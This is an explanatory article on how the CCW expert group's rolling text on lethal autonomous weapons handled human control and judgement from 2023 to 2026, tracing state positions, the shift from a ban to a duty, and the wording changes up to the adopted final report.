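# Human control wording in the CCW expert group's rolling text, 2023–2025, and the text adopted in 2026

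## The expert group, its mandate and the rolling text

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. From 2024 to 2026 a United Nations expert group in Geneva worked on the "rolling text", a draft of what an international instrument on such weapons might contain. States argued most over its wording on human control, meaning the part people must play when armed forces use an autonomous weapon. In 2025 the draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for this. The group adopted a shorter, altered text by consensus on 4 September 2026.

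### The convention and its consensus rule

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention itself contains only general provisions. Its bans and restrictions are in five protocols, each on one type of weapon or its effects. Protocol IV, for instance, prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Some states wanted a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

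The main argument for doing the work under the CCW is its membership. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, counted 128 states parties in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a May 2025 briefing to UN member states, and said they "include all major military powers". The United States, Russia and China are all parties to the CCW, though none of them joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

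States parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, at first informally. In 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE, or "the expert group"), which began work in 2017, according to Digital Watch's running summary of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group is open to any state party. Other states, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), universities and campaign groups attend as observers. *Chair's summary* (in den Bosch, 2024) records that 75 states parties and 19 non-governmental organisations attended the August 2024 session.

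The group decides by consensus. In UN practice this means that no state formally objects, so one state can keep a sentence out of a report or block the whole report, even if a majority supports it. The group ended its 2020 round of work without a substantive report and in 2021 again failed to agree on conclusions. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, more than half the membership, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Yet the parties' Review Conference that November could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

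A state can join a consensus without sharing other states' interpretation of the text, and can put its own on record. Türkiye did so on the last day of the 2026 session, when its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to the United Nations' speech-recognition transcript of the meeting. Other states may read the same adopted words as a real requirement.

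The British disarmament group Article 36 predicted in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) that states would weaken the text and probably fail to agree on it. It urged them to move to a forum "where progress cannot be blocked". In den Bosch told the May 2025 meeting that a slow agreement "with everybody on board" was worth more than a quick one with little support among the main military powers. States did reach agreement, but the text was weakened, as Article 36 had predicted. Human Rights Watch considered the final report a sufficient basis for negotiations but called it "significantly watered down".

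### Three rules on attack

Most of the argument about human control concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how war is fought. The rolling text repeatedly refers to three IHL rules that govern attacks.

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and is no longer a lawful target once it returns to ordinary service.

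Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. For example, a commander would have to hold fire if the only way to destroy a single parked army lorry were to bring down the inhabited apartment block next to it.

Precautions in attack are the steps that people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must take, as far as feasible, to verify the target and spare civilians. For the bus, someone would have to check who is on board shortly before the strike and call off the attack if the passengers are civilians.

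All three rules depend on facts at the place and moment of the attack, and with an autonomous weapon those facts can change between the last human decision and the strike. During that interval, according to an ICRC description that Article 36 quotes, the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", nor the exact time and place at which force will land. If the bus returns to civilian service after a soldier has activated the weapon, a lawful decision may lead to an unlawful result. The law binds only people and states, and nobody in the expert group proposed to put a machine under a legal duty. A person must therefore be able to apply the rules, and the drafting dispute was about how close to the strike that person must be and how much they must know.

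### The 2023 mandate

In November 2023 the annual meeting of states parties gave the expert group a new mandate, its first to run for three years. The group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", together with "other possible measures". The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) reproduces the full decision, which also required the group to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus. The group was to meet for ten days a year, preferably finish before the end of 2025, and report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. It did not finish by the end of 2025 and used all thirty days.

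The 2023 mandate left open the largest question, whether the instrument would be legally binding. An "instrument" can be a treaty, but diplomats also use the word for a non-binding political declaration. Digital Watch records four options that had been under discussion since at least 2021: a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, or no further legal measures. A supporter of any of the four could accept the mandate. It did not specify whether the elements should restate the law or add to it, or guarantee that negotiations would follow. In May 2025, In den Bosch said that agreeing a binding instrument "goes beyond our present mandate", and in the last week of talks France was still reminding colleagues that the text was "not a treaty".

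This openness made the mandate possible but made drafting harder, because the choice of verb in a legal text depends on the type of text. For this reason, on 3 September 2026 the Chair deleted from the draft final report a paragraph on the manufacture and acquisition of weapons that armed forces could not use lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which "implies treaty language", while "should" risked "watering down existing obligations", and he could find no third verb. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but continued to work with the text.

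The final report also left the question open. The Chair presented it a few days later at the Review Conference's preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Chair listed two recommendations: that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and that it decide, again by consensus, how the group's work would continue.

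### Who wrote the rolling text, and what "provisional" meant

The Chair compiled the rolling text from proposals and answers to his written questions, which states had submitted before and during the first session of 2024, and from online consultations he held that May and June. He presented it at the second session, in August, and later called it his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like. He revised it after each round of comments, and delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland collected views for him as "Friends of the Chair".

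A phrase in the rolling text is therefore evidence of what the Chair thought might win acceptance, but only weak evidence of what any particular state wanted. The states' own papers and statements are better evidence of that, though they also leave gaps. On 3 September 2026 the Chair moved paragraphs 34 to 37, on the role of the human, from the public reading to an informal meeting that evening, so part of the final bargaining over control has no public transcript.

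The opening sentence of the rolling text can make the draft look more settled than it was. In the first version, and still in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December 2025 (LAWS, for "lethal autonomous weapons systems", is the UN's term for autonomous weapons), the group "provisionally found consensus" on the wording that follows, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". That sentence was already there in July 2024, before delegations had read through the draft together even once. The draft was wording for states to adopt at the end, if they got that far. Until then, any state could reopen any phrase, or accept one clause only on condition of what happened to another. Wording could therefore stay in the draft for two years and be removed in the last week. After the adoption, Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and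 of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

### The five boxes

The first version of the rolling text had headings. By November 2024 the Chair had arranged the material in five numbered boxes, which he kept until the end of 2025.

Box I contained the characterisation, which describes the weapons the text covers. States would not agree to call it a definition. The version in the final report covers any combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The exact wording is in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

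Box II covered the application of IHL. Its main points were that IHL applies in full to autonomous weapons, as it does to every other weapon, and that its obligations fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

Box III, the core of the rolling text, covered prohibitions and regulations. It followed what delegates call the two-tier approach, which prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL and regulates the rest. In the December 2025 version, paragraph 6 made human judgement and control necessary for lawful use, and paragraph 7 listed measures to secure them, such as limits on the duration and area of an operation.

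Box IV set out further measures for the period before a weapon enters service and for the rest of its life. These included legal reviews of new weapons, tests under realistic conditions, training, and steps against bias in data sets. The box also covered automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement.

Box V covered responsibility and accountability, which stay with people because, in the words of the text, they "cannot be transferred to machines". Drafts of this box provided for a responsible human chain of command. The December 2025 draft also provided for interfaces that operators can understand and for the investigation of incidents.

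The rolling text addressed human control in more than one box. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) located the general link between human control and lawful use in Box II and the detailed rules in Box III. By December 2025 the general link had moved to Box III, and Box IV had a separate provision on control across the weapon's whole life cycle. Comparing only Box III across the versions would therefore make the general link look new in 2025, although it was already in Box II of the November 2024 draft.

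Neither the first version of the rolling text nor the December 2025 version contains the older phrase "meaningful human control". The phrase was contentious well before 2023. The campaign group Article 36, which had brought it into the debate a decade earlier, and other campaigners used it to mark a "red line" beyond which a weapon should be illegal, so a government that accepted the phrase could seem to accept a new prohibition. The United States had long preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording in its own military policy.

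### The versions and their dates

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* and *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* give the dates of most drafts from those two years. The dates for 2026 come from the official document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The table includes both complete texts and the partial revisions that the Chair issued during sessions.

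| Date | Version | Extent and arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | First rolling text | Complete; headings, no numbered boxes |
| 27, 28 and 30 August 2024 | Revisions during the session | Characterisation only |
| 8 November 2024 | Revised rolling text | Complete; five boxes |
| 5 and 6 March 2025 | Revisions during the session | Boxes I and II, then Box III |
| 12 May 2025 | Updated rolling text | Complete; five boxes; first use of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
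| 3 and 4 September 2025 | Revisions during the session | Box I only |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | Complete; five boxes |
| 5 June 2026 | Last rolling text | Complete; no boxes |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1) | Text of 5 June as paragraphs 25 to 46 |
| 11 August 2026 | Chair's additional suggestions | Proposals for discussion, not a new draft |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft final report (CRP.1/Rev.1) | Former paragraph 34 deleted; former paragraph 36, on human judgement and control, now 35 |
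| 4 September 2026 | Final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) | Adopted by consensus |

Reaching Critical Will lists rolling texts dated 8 and 26 November 2024, but these are probably the same text, because Article 36's briefing note has the later date in its title and links to the file of 8 November. The final report is dated 4 September 2026 because the Chair had the meeting "stop the clock" that afternoon, a diplomatic device that lets a session run past its deadline while officially remaining on the same day. Human Rights Watch wrote that the session actually ended in the early hours of 5 September, and the news agency AFP, in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), also reported an agreement that Saturday.

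Paragraph numbers change from one version to the next, so a reader given a number without a date may look up the wrong clause. The restriction of autonomous weapons to certain military targets was paragraph 6(C)(iv) of Box III in November 2024, 6(D)(iv) in May 2025 and 7(E) in December 2025. It had been removed by July 2026, which the ICRC said it regretted. The main requirement of human judgement and control was in paragraph 6 of Box III in December 2025, paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft and paragraph 35 from 3 September. The next day, Türkiye referred to paragraph 36(d), which is a different provision and covers how far a weapon may depart from the mission parameters a human has set.

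## Human control as a prohibition and as a duty

The two-tier approach of Box III, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, allowed drafters to ban weapons that operate without human control or to require armed forces to keep control of the weapons they use. *Laws for LAWS*, a briefing from Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation (FES), reported that a broad range of countries favoured doing both.

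The approach only makes sense if a text covers more weapons than it bans. The ICRC made this point in March 2025, according to *2nd Meeting* (2025), a United Nations transcript of the session. It wanted a broad characterisation in Box I and stressed that a weapon would not be illegal merely because it fitted the description. Germany warned at the same meeting that a characterisation covering only fully autonomous weapons would make the approach "meaningless", presumably because nothing would be left to regulate.

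A hypothetical case shows how a ban and a duty differ. Suppose a state's arms industry develops a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its sensors find a target. This one picks its own search area after launch, and nobody can call it back. The state stores some and exports others, and years later the importing state launches one in a war. If a treaty bans the development, possession, transfer and use of weapons without human control, the exporting state breaks it long before the war, and the importing state breaks it on delivery. If the treaty only requires states to keep control of the weapons they use, only the importing state breaks it, and not until the launch.

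The duty also covers conduct that the ban does not. Another munition might have a recall link and an adjustable search area. The ban would not apply to it, because a careful crew could control it, but a commander who sent it over a town for ten hours and assigned nobody to watch it would still break the duty.

A ban reaches this far only if its wording provides for it. A clause that banned only the use of uncontrollable weapons would let the exporting state build and sell the munition. It could still affect procurement indirectly. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check whether the law would prohibit the use of a new weapon before they adopt it, so a ban on use would give their reviewers a reason to reject an uncontrollable weapon.

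### What the earlier proposals did with control

The rolling text drew on proposals that states put forward in 2022 and 2023. *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), sponsored by Argentina and ten other states, was the most ambitious. It was a complete draft of the sixth protocol that some CCW members wanted. Seven of the eleven sponsors were Latin American, and the others were Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. UNODA lists fourteen sponsors for the paper the sponsors submitted in 2023, after Colombia, Palestine and Peru joined.

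The 2022 draft included human control in both a prohibition and a duty. Article 3 banned seven acts, from development and possession to transfer and use, for weapons "designed to be used to conduct attacks outside meaningful human control". It also obliged each state to retain meaningful human control over the whole life cycle of any weapon with autonomy. Read literally, the ban applied only if a second condition was also met, because the word "and" links the lack of control to use that does not comply with the principles of IHL or the dictates of public conscience. A weapon outside human control that met those standards would therefore escape the ban. The sponsors may not have intended this, but anyone who turned the article into law would have had to decide whether to require both conditions.

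The main European text also dates from August 2022. The *Working paper* (2022) from Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden asked states to outlaw weapons operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and to require "appropriate human control" over other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. This ban, too, covered development, production and acquisition as well as use. However, the word "completely" set a very high threshold. A defender of the loitering munition could argue that it was not completely outside human control because an officer had decided to launch it.

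The seven European states regarded their ban as part of existing law. They reasoned that weapons which cannot comply with IHL are "de facto prohibited", and that weapons completely outside human control are "therefore" unlawful. They wanted states to acknowledge this and commit to acting on it at home.

Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* in March 2023, and UNODA's list adds Poland for a later revision. The draft articles contain neither a ban on weapons without human control nor a general duty to keep such control. Instead, they derive rules on design from the existing ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully. For example, states must not design an autonomous weapon to target civilians, or to carry out engagements for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible.

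The draft articles mention control only over a weapon's effects. States may develop an autonomous weapon only if its effects in attacks are "capable of being anticipated and controlled" as distinction and proportionality require. The loitering munition could pass this test if trials showed that its strikes stayed within predictable limits, even though nobody could recall it. Under Article 7, the draft articles create no legal obligation. Still, the sponsors were willing in 2023 to write rules about design and development, which other states refused to do in 2026.

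Austria, Palestine and Pakistan submitted their own papers in 2023. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, all three called for bans on weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. Such a ban therefore had support beyond Latin America when the Chair began compiling the rolling text.

### How the ban left the rolling text

The first rolling text, of July 2024, combined elements of these proposals. It included a ban, "LAWS that operate without appropriate control or human judgement are prohibited," and a duty under which states "must" ensure appropriate control and human judgement across the whole life cycle. Article 36 noted in its comments that a further rule, on effects that users can anticipate and control, came from the draft articles. The control ban did not name the acts it covered, so it was unclear whether a state could build such a weapon if it did not use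 it.

The November 2024 version seems to have settled on the narrower reading. Digital Watch summarises the clause as a prohibition on "employing" weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. Under that wording, the exporting state could legally have built, stored and sold the loitering munition, and only the launch would have been illegal. Article 36 nevertheless welcomed paragraphs 5 to 7 of Box III as a widely supported "two-tier structure of positive obligation and prohibition on control".

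The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 no longer contained the ban. Box III still prohibited three things in the conduct of war: using weapons that are unlawful by nature, using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and attacking civilians. None of these clauses mentioned human control, which remained only in paragraphs 6 and 7, as something that "is needed" for lawful use and that states "should ensure".

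"Duty" is a strong word for the December 2025 wording, which uses "should" where the July 2024 text used "must". In texts of this kind, "should" normally marks a recommendation. If the importing state launched its munition under the November 2024 wording, a critic could point to a ban on that kind of weapon. Under the December 2025 wording, the critic would have to show that the munition was indiscriminate or that its users could not foresee its effects. Otherwise, the critic could only complain that the state had ignored a recommendation.

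The two-tier approach itself survived. On 3 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland set three tests for the revised draft report, one of which was that it keep "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". The United States adopted the same tests, and both states judged, on a first reading, that the draft passed this one, although it did not ban weapons without human control. The two-tier approach leaves open whether human control belongs in the ban.

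Some states that had earlier supported the ban accepted the duty instead. According to the United Nations transcript, Panama, a sponsor of draft Protocol VI, told the group on 1 September that states had created the group to regulate weapons operating without human control. In the same statement, Panama accepted the paragraph on human control and judgement, with Ireland's proposed changes, for the sake of consensus.

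### From existing law to rules for these weapons

At an online meeting in January 2026, the Chair explained that he had moved the control sentence from Box II to Box III because Box II covered existing obligations under IHL, while Box III covered obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Acheson (2026) described the meeting for the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

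The move affected what a state would concede by accepting the sentence. In Box II, the sentence appeared among statements of what the law already requires of everyone. A state that accepted it there would find it hard to deny that it already had a duty of human control, whether or not the group ever produced an instrument. In Box III, the sentence looked like a rule that a future instrument would introduce, which would bind only the states that joined, and only if the instrument was binding.

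The new placement also had an advantage for supporters of stricter rules, because a rule written for one kind of weapon can require more than the general law does. Ireland argued on 2 September 2026 that IHL is "a floor, not a ceiling", according to the United Nations transcript. It pointed to Amended Protocol II, the CCW's protocol on mines and booby-traps, which contains technical design requirements that general IHL does not clearly prescribe. The ICRC added that Article 3 of that protocol restates general rules, while Articles 4 to 7 set specific ones for the devices concerned. On this model, control could be a specific rule in Box III without implying that the general law did not address it.

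The boxes separated old obligations from new ones only imperfectly. Human Rights Watch, commenting on the December version, observed that the first five paragraphs of Box III "largely reiterate" existing IHL. Paragraph 6 described control as a means of complying with the law, so a state could still read it as a statement of what the law implies. In June 2026 the Chair dropped the boxes, removing the only visible division between old and new obligations.

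States continued to argue over the same division, now paragraph by paragraph. The ICRC told the group on 1 September that human control over a weapon's effects was not "a new rule or standard", since IHL already requires users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Two days later, the United States asked that the text state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle.

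To settle the matter for the whole text, Türkiye proposed a clause on 2 September under which the elements would not "create, alter, or expand rights and obligations of states". The text would then require a state to keep human control only as far as existing law already did, and a state that saw no such rule in existing law would take on no new duty. The Chair was reluctant to add the clause. Türkiye had also asked him to soften many of the verbs, and he compared doing both to wearing a belt and braces.

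### The paragraph on making and acquiring weapons

The December 2025 text no longer contained the control ban, but one of its prohibitions still applied beyond the battlefield. Paragraph 4 of Box III prohibited states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used in compliance with IHL. The test was lawful use and did not include human control. The exporting state in the example would have broken the rule only if its munition had no lawful use, which the state would surely dispute.

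The paragraph also had an exception that let states keep, acquire or transfer such weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, in the smallest quantity necessary, if they destroyed them afterwards. Acheson reported that several observers at the January 2026 meeting called this a loophole. The Chair replied that he had taken the wording from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. His critics found the comparison weak because that convention is a binding treaty that bans a defined set of weapons, while the rolling text would allow states to keep weapons that IHL already prohibits. One participant added that the Chair had copied the exception without the convention's reporting and transparency obligations, and wanted the paragraph removed.

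By the summer of 2026 the paragraph was number 34 and no longer had its exception, which drew opposition from another side. India told the group on 2 September that the exception had balanced the rule, and that IHL prohibitions "generally cover use". It offered to work on the wording, but suggested that the draft's last paragraph, on taking the elements into account in design, development and use, already covered most of the concern.

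Türkiye asked for the wording to be deleted entirely. It objected that "shall" created a free-standing obligation with direct consequences for defence planning, procurement and industrial policy. In its view, states ban the manufacture and stockpiling of weapons only through treaties negotiated for that purpose, such as those on chemical weapons, biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

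This argument is serious as an account of existing law but less convincing as a reason to leave the subject out. The treaties Türkiye listed show that states can ban manufacture when they want to, and the group's task was to formulate elements of a possible instrument. Türkiye answered that a non-binding set of elements was the wrong place to legislate.

As a compromise, France proposed keeping a single sentence with the verb "shall" and leaving the difficult cases for later technical talks: research, weapons developed only to test countermeasures, and responsibility after a transfer. The ICRC had asked states in August to retain the paragraph. The Chair removed it on 3 September because no acceptable verb had been found, but he acknowledged that the subject might return in negotiations on an instrument. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the decision, and Armenia regretted that the revised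 draft did not address the transfer of autonomous military technology or its diversion to other users.

The revised draft still dealt with the period before use, but through procedures such as legal reviews and testing. It also kept a closing paragraph, which the Chair had reworded. In the previous draft, that paragraph provided that states "should" take the elements into account in design, development and use. Russia and the United States had asked the Chair to cut it, Russia because it overlapped with the paragraph on legal reviews and the United States because it was unclear what states were supposed to do. Neither the procedures nor the closing paragraph would have forbidden the exporting state to build the loitering munition.

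### Whether a separate ban is needed

Human Rights Watch and Article 36 both argue that the duty is not enough. With the unstated steps filled in, their argument is this:

1. Lawful attacks depend on people who can judge the facts and limit the effects.
2. The design of some autonomous weapons makes this impossible, however careful the user is.
3. A duty to keep control does not solve the problem. No user of such a weapon could fulfil it, and it places no obligation on those who make or sell the weapon.
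4. The general ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully does not solve it reliably either, because it does not mention control and each state decides for itself whether its weapon is covered.
5. A text therefore needs an explicit ban on weapons that lack human control.

In 2019 the expert group concluded by consensus that human judgement is essential for the lawful use of autonomous weapons. Article 36 argues that states should prohibit weapons that "do not allow for" meaningful human control, and that armed forces should use all other autonomous weapons only under such control. Human Rights Watch says that paragraphs 6 and 7 of the December 2025 text set out positive obligations, but that the text "does not make clear that a lack of such control warrants a prohibition". The organization would accept either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgement and control"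 as the wording of the ban.

The usual objection is to the fourth step. IHL already prohibits using any weapon that cannot be used lawfully, and the expert group has repeated this by consensus. If lawful use depends on human judgement, the existing rule already covers a weapon that excludes human judgement, and another ban adds nothing. The United States used similar reasoning on 2 September 2026 against the separate ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, refusing to support "creating a new prohibition that is already covered by existing prohibitions".

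This reply assumes that a weapon without human control can never be used lawfully, which not everyone who gives the reply has accepted. The seven European states accepted this premise in 2022 for weapons completely outside human control, so they could consistently say that a ban restates existing law. The American-led draft articles do not contain it. A government that rejects the premise may think an uncontrolled weapon is lawful as long as it reliably hits the right targets. For that government, a ban would be new law, and it would have to oppose the ban on its merits rather than as a repetition. Repetition is a weak objection anyway, because the text's other prohibitions mostly restate existing rules.

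Supporters of the ban also have difficulty defining what counts as a lack of control. Singapore gave the example of an air defence weapon facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene. If control means the ability to intervene, the ban would outlaw that weapon, even at sea with no civilians nearby. If setting limits in advance is enough, the weapon would be legal, but the ban would cover little more than the rule against weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. It would still have a practical benefit, because a government lawyer could apply it to a design before anyone built the weapon.

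The ICRC's position suggests that other bans could achieve part of what the control ban was meant to do. On 1 September it described control as a "layered response" that rules out the weapons that are hardest to control and restricts the others. In its August paper listing what the draft still lacked, the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for a restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, but it did not ask for the control ban to return. The two rules it requested are probably easier to apply, since a reviewer can check what a weapon's makers have programmed it to attack. They would not cover every weapon that Article 36 has in mind. If the loitering munition searched only for tanks, it would satisfy both rules, and its legality would depend on whether its users could anticipate and limit its effects.

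## "Involvement", "judgement" and "control": the choice of nouns

The wording on the human role changed four times between July 2024 and September 2026. The table lists the main phrase in each complete version and in the Chair's suggestions of August 2026, where the last change first appeared.

| Version | Phrase | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" (characterisation); "appropriate control and human judgment" (duty on states) | |
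| November 2024 | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | "Human" now stands before "control"; "involvement" goes |
| 12 May 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The two nouns change places |
| 18 December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | None |
| 5 June and 7 July 2026 | "human judgement and control" | "Context-appropriate" goes from the main sentence |
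| 11 August 2026 (suggestions) | "control and human judgement" | "Control" comes first, without "human" |
| 4 September 2026 (final report) | "control and human judgement" | None |

"Involvement" was never the main noun. In the July 2024 draft, which Article 36 reproduced in full, the word appears only in the characterisation, in a sentence about weapons that need no more than nominal human input after activation. The draft's ban and duty already referred to control. The duty put "control" first and "human" only before "judgment", and the final report returned almost to that order. Türkiye confirmed the final phrase a few hours before the adoption, when it told the group how it understood the "references throughout the text to control and human judgment", according to the United Nations transcript.

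According to the United Nations transcript, Norway traced that order in March 2025 to two earlier decisions. In 2019 the group concluded that human judgement is essential, and in 2023 states agreed that "control" is needed to uphold compliance with the law, without stating whose control. Combining the two agreed sentences without adding anything gives "control and human judgement", whereas "human control" needed a new agreement.

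At the same meeting South Korea sided with the United States, which already wanted "control and human judgment", and offered "human judgment and control" as an alternative. The Chair used South Korea's alternative in May 2025 and the American word order in August 2026.

### What the three words mean

"Involvement" is the broadest of the three nouns. An engineer who trains the target-recognition software is involved in an attack, and so is a soldier who only switches the weapon on. "Judgement" is narrower because it requires somebody to assess something. "Control" means power over what the weapon does.

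Pakistan distinguished human judgement from human control in September 2025. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, summarises Pakistan's definitions. Human judgement means answering the legal questions of whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Human control means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping one under way, or changing its method or target.

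Pakistan wanted the text to include both "judgement" and "control". It told the March 2025 meeting that "judgement without control is meaningless" and gives only an illusion of oversight. It had in mind cases like this hypothetical one. An operator launches a munition that searches a stretch of road for tanks. Ten minutes into the flight, she sees on a clear video feed that families are sheltering beside the only tank in the area. She correctly concludes that a strike would be disproportionate, but the munition has no recall link, so it strikes anyway.

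The second operator has a button that will stop any attack at any time, but his screen shows only a target number and a countdown. He has all the power that Pakistan's definition of control calls for, but no basis for deciding when to use it. Whether he stops every attack or none, he is not applying the law. Norway described people in this position at the same meeting as "automatons pushing buttons when prompted".

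Whether the second operator has control depends on the definition. In Pakistan's terms, he has control but lacks judgement. He would probably lack meaningful control under a wider definition, such as that in Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which treats users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key component. Several governments also used "control" in this wider sense. France told the group in March 2025 that it had always taken human control to include judgement, and Norway agreed that judgement was "part and parcel" of control. Norway still wanted both words in the text because, without an adjective such as "meaningful", a reader might take "control" to mean only control of the button.

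Suppose the first operator had limited the munition before launch to a fifteen-minute flight over a road that civilians had already left. Hankyoreh 21 gives limits on area, duration and target characteristics as examples of control, so on Pakistan's definition she would have exercised some control in advance, with or without a recall link. Pakistan's distinction identifies the two things a person needs, but does not specify how late in the attack the person must still have them.

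The ICRC understood the 2026 draft's list of practical measures to follow this distinction. On 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript, it connected the first measure, an assessment within a responsible chain of command, with judgement. It connected the other three with control. These were limits on the operation, a bar on unauthorised changes to the mission, and a means of deactivating the weapon. Observers from Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security wanted to make the division explicit, with one paragraph for judgement and the next for control. They also wanted the text to specify whose judgement counts, and proposed "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase from existing IHL. Without such a phrase, a government could cite the judgement of almost anyone, including a programmer who had left the company years earlier.

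### The American case for "judgment"

The United States would have preferred to leave out the term "human control". Its own policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them. It also requires rigorous verification, realistic testing and legal review. *Human Responsibility Retained*, a May 2026 article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at West Point, describes the 2023 version as the foundation of the American position in Geneva.

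"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The appropriate level depends on the system, the mission and even the function within one weapon. In the Lieber Institute article's example, a system defending against drones in a high-threat area may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city.

The best argument for "judgment" is that the rules on attack govern decisions. Proportionality depends on what the commander could expect from the information available at the time, not on whether the commander could still steer the weapon afterwards. A gunner cannot control a shell in flight, but the attack can be lawful if someone chose the target properly before firing. The American delegation made a related point on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. It argued that automated controls have been part of weapons for decades and have given effect to human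 decisions about what IHL requires.

According to the Lieber Institute article, the United States is also concerned that too much emphasis on technical control over machines can obscure the commander's responsibility for the decision to kill. For example, an armed force might carefully check that the stop button works but never check whether anyone had good reason to attack.

Artillery is only partly comparable to an autonomous weapon. A gunner's side picks a particular place to hit, and the shell lands within a minute or so. An autonomous weapon may take hours to find a target of the type its user chose, so the user's earlier judgement covers much less of what happens.

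The level of judgement considered "appropriate" can also fall under pressure, as the Lieber Institute article acknowledges. It cites the Israeli system Lavender, which generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in the first phase of the Gaza war. Operators reportedly spent as little as twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. Lavender recommended targets but did not attack them, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the rolling text's sense. But it shows that a procedure can include a person's judgement in every decision and still leave that person in much the same position as the operator with the button and the blank screen.

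The American standard may contain much of what other states call control. According to the Lieber Institute article, commanders and operators must be able to understand the system's functions, intervene in them and override them when necessary. If that is how the Pentagon applies its directive, the United States objects less to the substance of control than to an international standard of control. Its delegation told the group in September 2026 that control and judgement help states to implement IHL but "are not and should not be legal rules or standards". An agreed international standard would be harder to get out of than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite at will.

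In March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan objected on 1 September that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. It argued that a diligent commander would satisfy a standard of care "whatever the system was capable of doing". The operator who watches her munition strike the families has acted in good faith and with care, so she would meet the American wording, but she would fail a requirement of capacity unless the limits she set before launch counted.

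By September the United States had accepted that human beings need to make certain judgements and give effect to them "through control directly or indirectly", including by measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this. The United States no longer objected to the noun "control", but it still objected to the adjective in front of it.

### "Involvement" and the "human element"

Finland told the group in March 2025 that it would have preferred "context-appropriate human involvement", as the United Kingdom had suggested the day before. It could accept "human control" as a compromise, but only with the qualifier "context-appropriate", which it called a necessary caveat.

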